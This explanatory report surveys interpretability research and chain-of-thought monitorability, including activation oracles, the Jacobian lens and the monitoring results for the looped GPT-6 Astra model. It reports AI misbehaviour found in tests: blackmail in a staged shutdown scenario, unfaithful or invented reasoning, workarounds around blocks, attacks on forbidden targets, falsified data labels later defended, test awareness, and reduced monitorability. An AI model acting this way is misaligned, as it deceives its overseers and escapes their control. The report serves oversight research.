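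*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its triggers, the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is part of both answers, since the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automated description of the neuron's triggers did not mention John.

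In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This supports the general picture, but it is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could pass their test while contributing different concepts in different contexts. They also found that a fact is usually spread over many neurons, so many of them have to be changed before the model gets it wrong. The neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. Nanda worries about cases like this, where the behaviour belongs to a group of neurons, but in these examples the individual neurons gave some clue to what the group was doing.

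The practical results look much like DeepMind's from the year before. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by their apparent meanings and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. A developer with good examples is still better off training a classifier, but readable neurons are more useful when there are none, as is usually the case with hidden motives.

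## Can a network's internal states be translated into plain language?

After labelling a network's parts, investigators still have to work out what the parts do together. Another family of methods converts a whole activation into words, so that people can read what the network is representing without examining its neurons or features one by one. However, a fluent description may still be wrong.

### The logit lens

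The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, requires no additional training. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. A language model ends with a table of weights that turns its last activation into a score for every token (word or word fragment) it can output. The logit lens applies that table to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

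This works because each layer adds its results to a running total, so an activation a few layers from the end is already nearly in the format the output table uses. In earlier layers, the format differs more and the lists become hard to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) cites earlier work that applied the logit lens to two-step questions and found the unstated intermediate step in the middle layers.

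However, a list of single tokens is a limited description, because it doesn't show how the words relate to one another and doesn't let a reader ask follow-up questions.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations. An oracle starts out as a copy of the model under study. To use it, researchers record an activation v from the original model and write a question with a placeholder in it, such as "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the placeholder, they add v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

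h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the method doubles v to match h's length and adds the result, (6, 8), to h. The oracle then answers in words.

The oracle was trained to match known answers on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions given to a model, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations.

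The researchers then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. One group played the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. When the word was "tree", an oracle reading the model's activations identified both the word and the model's attempt to get the user to guess it. Across the Taboo models, the oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. In another test, models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

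On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that needed no access to the model's internal states did better than the oracle. This method had the model write the user's next message, starting with words such as "The secret is".

An accuracy of 21% is far better than chance when the answer could be any word in the vocabulary, but an investigator would still get a wrong answer about four times in five. The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, and often gave answers based on little information. Their answers count as leads, the lowest of the four grades of evidence.

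### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle learns from questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to train without known answers, using two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation, h, and writes a few short paragraphs, z. A reconstructor then tries to reproduce h from z alone.

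Both models learn from the reconstruction error, the squared distance also used to train sparse autoencoders. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its output closer to h, while reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Their finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

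The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the descriptions are readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which by itself brought the fraction to about 0.3 or 0.4.

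As an example, the researchers reused the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's real activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time, and one line ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

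On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, but sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, the score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the scores are useful only for comparing autoencoders.

Autoencoders also take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors of longer transcripts have to choose which parts to examine.

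### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, improved the logit lens instead. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would alter the network's final activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gave them one table per layer, J, which converts that layer's format into the final one. Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian, so the researchers named the method the Jacobian lens. Apart from a rescaling step, the two lenses differ by one multiplication, where U is the model's output table:

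logit lens: scores = U·h

Jacobian lens: scores = U·J·h

Suppose the output table reads the score for "spider" from the first entry of an activation and the score for "eight" from the second, but a middle layer stores them in the opposite order. The logit lens would read the activation (0.2, 0.9) as mostly "eight". J swaps the entries to give (0.9, 0.2), which the output table correctly reads as mostly "spider".

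The averaging is important because a calculation on one prompt would mix up a concept with how the model is using it there. The average over many prompts picks out directions that incline the model to say a word if the occasion arises.

Each token has its own direction in the activations, and typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that one can build by adding together a few of these directions. They can split any activation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so by this measure most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

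The researchers tested whether the small part matters by swapping one concept for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. On fifty such questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

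A stricter test used a representation of the middle step that the researchers had found without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step. Only about 10 to 15% of its variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, so that later layers could not reintroduce the new concept there. Share of variance is evidently a poor guide to how much each part of a representation contributes to this kind of reasoning.

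Many other tasks bypass the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judging whether a text was positive or negative. Anthropic's summary says the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a slight overstatement. Accuracy on mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps.

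The experiment that came closest to examining motives put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario as an AI assistant reading emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to fakes and tests. The model then said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and its blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. It still refused in the large majority of runs, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong. Recognising the test was therefore only one cause of its good behaviour.

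The readings are still ambiguous. In other examples from the same work, "fake" appears both when a model suspects that somebody has fabricated its search results and when it is about to fabricate a software bug. The lens doesn't show who is faking what. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that if a model has practised a misbehaviour enough, it might carry it out without the J-space, as it does when continuing a Spanish passage.

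The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache examined the work from the perspective of that theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the Anthropic researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Their review is useful scrutiny from outside the company, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

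### Asking the model itself

A much simpler approach is to ask the model what is going on inside it. But models have learned from a great deal of human writing about inner life, so they can produce a convincing answer whether or not it is true. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore used a test where he knew the right answer. In these experiments, which first appeared in 2025, he added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, a later re-examination, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best.

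A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a model that always claimed to notice an injection would never miss one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant, a role it learns in the later stages of training, so the ability seems to come largely from those stages.

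Noticing a change and identifying it appear to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could often detect a change without being able to identify it. They tended to make up a common, concrete answer such as "apple". A model's report that something is wrong could therefore deserve more trust than its explanation of what changed.

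The J-space may explain part of this. Gurnee and colleagues planted concepts along its directions, and Sonnet 4.5 reported them in most trials. Disabling the 1% of the model's attention heads that best relayed J-space content cut the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it. When they planted nothing but made the model begin by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so even this apparent invention may have come from a real internal state.

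None of these experiments asked a model why it did something. A planted concept is a large artificial disturbance, and detecting one is very different from identifying which of several ordinary causes led to a decision. The model also had nothing to gain from lying, but a model with a hidden objective might.

### Could the description be invented?

Oracles and autoencoders don't depend on the honesty of the model under study in the same way, but they can make errors of their own. The translator might make something up, or it might recover the prompt from the activation and then reason about the prompt, a problem researchers call text inversion. Suppose the activation comes from a transcript in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. A translator that recovers this can guess that the model is afraid of replacement, and would make the same guess about a model that isn't afraid.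 *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text can match the score of an ideal one.

One remedy is to ask about something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of a hundred invented people. They gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food. With the full training set, oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of these answers must have come from the activations, since the prompt didn't contain them. The retrained open models got over 80% right when asked directly, though it is unclear how much of that knowledge was in the activations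 the oracle received.

In another control, the researchers cancelled out the text by running an original model and a retrained version on the same prompt and giving the oracle the difference between their activations. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the retraining, such as risky financial advice. This earned 2 out of 5, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Most of the retrained models behaved normally outside their narrow subject, so there may not have been much more to find.

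Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoders' descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. But nobody can check claims about what the model suspects or intends by comparing them with the text, and those claims matter more for understanding its motives.

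Reconstruction provides a partial check, because an invented claim should not help to rebuild the activation. On average, deleting true claims did more damage to the reconstruction than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. A good overall score also guarantees less than it seems to. A description that explains 70% of the variance leaves 30% unexplained, and the J-space accounts for at most 10%. In principle, a description could reach 70% while leaving out everything in the J-space. (The two figures come from different experiments, so this is a possibility and not a finding.)

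The researchers tested whether the descriptions contained a private code. They paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the plain meaning of the words carries most of the information. However, the initial training may have affected what the words describe. It used summaries by Claude, which was told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read the text. The verbalizer therefore learned to write about thoughts before it learned to tell whether they were there, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

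Interventions give stronger evidence. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit changed only how the descriptions portrayed the reward, so the effect is hard to explain as a push towards a particular word. But the result is fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment on the public version of the model.

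Evidence that an autoencoder's descriptions are accurate can sometimes come from outside the network. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, well before it replied, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

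No such record exists for a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of it rose and fell when it should. It flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions, and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model had never said it was being tested. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and it never rose when they made the prompts more realistic. But on the blackmail scenario it was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The researchers recommend using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

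A model may also represent things that no translator of this kind can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it, and the verbalizer could have the same limitation because it starts out as a copy of that model.

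## How much does a model's written reasoning reveal about its motives?

Many language models write out some of their internal work as a chain of thought, which anyone with access to it can read directly. Companies adopted the practice because it made models better at hard problems. The chain of thought also turned out to be the easiest place to look for a model's motives, although it doesn't always match what drove the decision.

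### Why long reasoning passes through text

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token. Activations pass up through the layers once per token, and a frontier model probably has around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Attention lets the model look back at earlier words, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed there. The model therefore can't solve a problem that takes more consecutive steps than it has layers for, unless it writes out intermediate results. In a chain of thought, it writes down a result, reads it back in at the bottom layer and continues from there. In an ordinary model, a result from the top layers has no other way back to the bottom.

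Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure the limit. Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a system can carry out without passing through readable text. For a standard model it is roughly

depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

The width is the number of entries in an activation, the length is the number of tokens in the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. A longer chain of thought within that length does not increase the depth, because every written token interrupts the opaque path. If the same model passed its activations from one step to the next instead of writing words, a thousand steps would raise the depth to about five million. No open model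 that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

Written reasoning makes the model a grey box, or partly transparent. Long chains of reasoning have to leave a trace in the text, but the model can do any reasoning that fits into a single pass through its layers without writing it down. People can read the trace because the model learned language from human writing and tends to use words in their usual senses, though later training can weaken that tendency.

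### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the real causes of what the model does. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict or detect the behaviour. Suppose the coding agent from earlier writes, "This test looks out of date, so I'll delete it," but its real motive is to get a passing grade. The reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor that reads it can still stop the deletion. The reasoning wouldn't help much in predicting whether the agent will cheat in some other way tomorrow, because that depends on the unstated motive.

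In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of two models' written reasoning by giving them exam questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A reader therefore can't conclude that a hint had no effect just because the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

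In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer and didn't mention the hint. This is worse than giving no reasons, because a reader who sees no reasons knows that something is missing.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that counting mentions is too strict. According to Exame's account of their 2026 paper, a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The objection lowers the estimate of how often reasoning is unfaithful, but it doesn't account for the invented arguments.

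Following a hint also takes hardly any computation, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. A plan that requires many dependent steps may need to be written out. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading models' reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that the method lets some misbehaviour through. The position paper, which had contributors from several competing companies, calls this opportunity fragile and asks developers to consider how their design and training decisions would affect it.

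### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for tracking whether that opportunity was shrinking. A model does a task, a second model (the monitor) answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the first model's answer. In process tests, the problem has few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor answers a question about a property of the result that the researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated to get its code to pass.

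In its basic form, the score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The second result fits the idea that text is a bottleneck, since a model that writes more has more chances to reveal what it is doing. A model that learns to solve problems with less writing will therefore be harder to monitor, even if what it writes is honest.

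### Recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, using recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary model sends each token through its stack of layers once. A looped model runs some of those layers again before it produces the next token. Raschka, who tries to calm the alarm about the technique, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 layers of computation with only 22 layers of weights.

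Looping is attractive because it improves the performance of a model of a given size. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones while using 50 to 90% less computing power.

The drawback is that the model never puts the results it passes around the loop into words. In Redwood's terms, the opaque depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes. If a model can do 44 consecutive steps instead of 22 before it writes a token, it can solve some problems without the intermediate notes they used to require. Researchers call reasoning in activations "neuralese". A looped model can still have a chain of thought, as Astra does, but the chain may leave out more steps.

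Looping a model's layers is no more opaque in itself than adding layers. Sixty layers run twice give about the same opaque depth as 120 layers run once. Looping is a concern because it is easier to increase the number of loops than the number of layers.

### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI released Astra's test results on 3 September and reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. It compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using three monitors, each given different information.

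| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| The reasoning, without actions or answers | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and answers, without the reasoning | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length.

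It remained on two tests, one of which used health questions where a patient's opinion could sway the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them, much as in the hint experiments. Astra's final answers on this test did acknowledge the influence more often than Sol's, so a monitor that read them could still find some of the evidence.

On coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, though not necessarily a sign of deliberate concealment. A model that calls a shortcut "tidying" might be misleading its reader, or it might itself represent the shortcut that way, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

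The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

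Astra also has far more control over what its reasoning looks like. A few months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated the lack of such control as reassuring. The test for this control gives a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters throughout. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed 60.9% of the instructions, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI found a similar rise, from 48% to 93% on its own samples, although control still weakened as the reasoning got longer.

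A model can be able to control its reasoning without using that control to mislead. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it succeeded more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning in unrelated text.

AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found that it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the reasoning, and for some long cybersecurity tasks up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

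A monitor can even perform worse when it can read a model's reasoning. In a later AISI simulation, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, examined records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation for the result. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses in the reasoning. AISI also points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases in which the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not, so this result does not show that monitors should ignore the reasoning.

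### How much did the architecture contribute?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to The Information's report before the test results came out, saying that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this is reassuring because GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and he promised to share more about the architecture later.

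A factor of two can still be a large change. Redwood Research found that open models had gained depth so slowly that doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary progress. The factor is also hard to interpret without knowing the model's design. If a model's early passes could read what its late passes had computed for previous words, results could travel from the top of the network to the bottom without becoming text, and the opaque path would get longer with every word. No public evidence shows that Astra does this, but OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to check.

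OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" the architecture was not the reason Astra had become better at controlling its reasoning. It was also fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it during training. The statement about architecture applies only to control, not to whether looping helped Astra solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported it as though it covered the whole fall in monitorability. Redwood considers the cause of the fall unclear, and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

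OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports part of the critics' case. It found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. So does lower perplexity, meaning that the model is better at predicting text before any training in reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Reasoning without written steps and controlling the chain of thought are both imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If that is right, giving up loops would remove only one of the causes.

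Many critics worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on a technical standard for the whole industry. Kahn reports that several experts feared OpenAI had made the technique respectable. The test results don't resolve this objection, because it concerns models that nobody has built yet.

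Some OpenAI staff were nearly as blunt. Tomek Korbak, who was first author on the 2025 position paper and had since joined the company, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that there was no good substitute for monitoring the reasoning. His colleague Micah Carroll called for developers to agree on shared limits. OpenAI has said it will not let the decline go past a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is also looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

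### Less misconduct, and less visible misconduct

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as both better aligned than Sol and harder to monitor. Both can be true, but some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned is less reliable because Astra is harder to monitor.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor look for misconduct. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious violations, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol 73 times. However, OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the models' reasoning, and other tests had shown that Astra's reasoning revealed less. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught less than half as large a share of Astra's violations as of Sol's. That would be a very large difference, but the flag counts alone don't rule it out.

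Tests that measure what a model did are better evidence here, and they also favour Astra. When a warning or an access restriction blocked a task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. On extremely hard hacking exercises with a forbidden target planted nearby, Sol attacked the target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. In simulated office work without special safety instructions, the share of runs with harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. It would be hard to explain all of these differences as a failure to read Astra's reasoning.

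AISI's results were less favourable. In its simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. Astra's written reasoning was informative here, because in a subset of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra always discussed in its reasoning what was in scope, and often went ahead anyway.

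A model might also behave well because it has noticed the test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excludes only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found explicit signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high effort setting. Because of that rate, and because it had tested for only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

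Apollo also asked Astra about its conduct afterwards. In one simulated research task, Astra had falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 in 100 for Sol. In some of the follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Follow-up questions can give a monitor more text to read, but the model may continue the deception in its answers.

The monitorability tests measure how well a monitor can tell cases apart when the truth is known, so a model doesn't score lower merely because it misbehaves less often. The number of violations that go undetected depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 tasks and its monitor catches 90% of those cases, leaving 10 undetected. If its successor misbehaves in only 50 but the monitor catches 70% of them, 15 go undetected.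 Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate this number for Astra in ordinary use.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo and three other organisations examine its models from inside the company. Six people from Apollo will work there for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim they will assess is that a model planning to subvert its developers would reveal the plan in its reasoning.

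## Can networks be built to be transparent, and at what cost?

The methods described so far all start with a finished network and try to work out what it learned. Developers could instead constrain the network during training so that its parts end up readable. Cammarata's retrained image network suggests that even fairly ordinary changes to the architecture can help. Researchers aiming for readable networks have gone much further, either by removing most of the connections between a network's parts or by deciding in advance what some of the parts will mean.

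In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024), who heads a company that builds transparent models, Guide Labs, argues for building networks this way. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, he argues, so nothing guarantees that a network is organised in a way people can read, and tools that assume it is may produce convincing explanations that don't reflect how the network works. He describes randomising the last layer of an image classifier and then applying fifteen popular methods for showing which parts of a picture affected its output. The results still looked plausible. This is a good reason to distrust those methods, but a weaker reason to distrust explanations that correctly predict new cases, as some of the neuron descriptions discussed earlier do.

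### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary "dense" language model, almost none of the weights are zero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which almost all of the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A weight of zero is a missing connection, so each neuron in these models can exchange information with only a few others. This makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons, and so reduces superposition.

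The researchers trained the models on Python code. To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They froze parts of the network at their average activation, which stops those parts from carrying information about the task, and kept only what the model needed to give the right answer a probability of about 86%. They did the same with a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers froze only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

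One task is to close a string, a piece of text inside a program, with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections. When the model reads the opening mark, one neuron activates for either kind of quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. To close the string, an attention head finds the position where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

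Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It has a detector for opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the text so far. A high average indicates a nested list. The researchers reasoned that this method should fail on long lists, because the average falls as the list gets longer. For example, if a nested list has two opening brackets and a flat list has one, their averages after 20 tokens are 0.10 and 0.05. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the circuit could mistake it for a shorter flat list. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

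This meets the strict standard for transparency set out at the start, because the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism. It also suggests that a sparse model can reveal something about dense ones. But the behaviour is tiny, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day.

The circuits are also less self-contained than they look in the diagrams. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the network, of which the task uses 9. For the bracket circuit, the researchers counted 283 connections, plus 1,217 more from parts they had left out as redundant. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. Some nodes do other jobs on other kinds of text. Freezing a part at its average is a fairly lenient test of whether it is irrelevant, and the circuits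 do worse on a harsher test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with values taken from other text.

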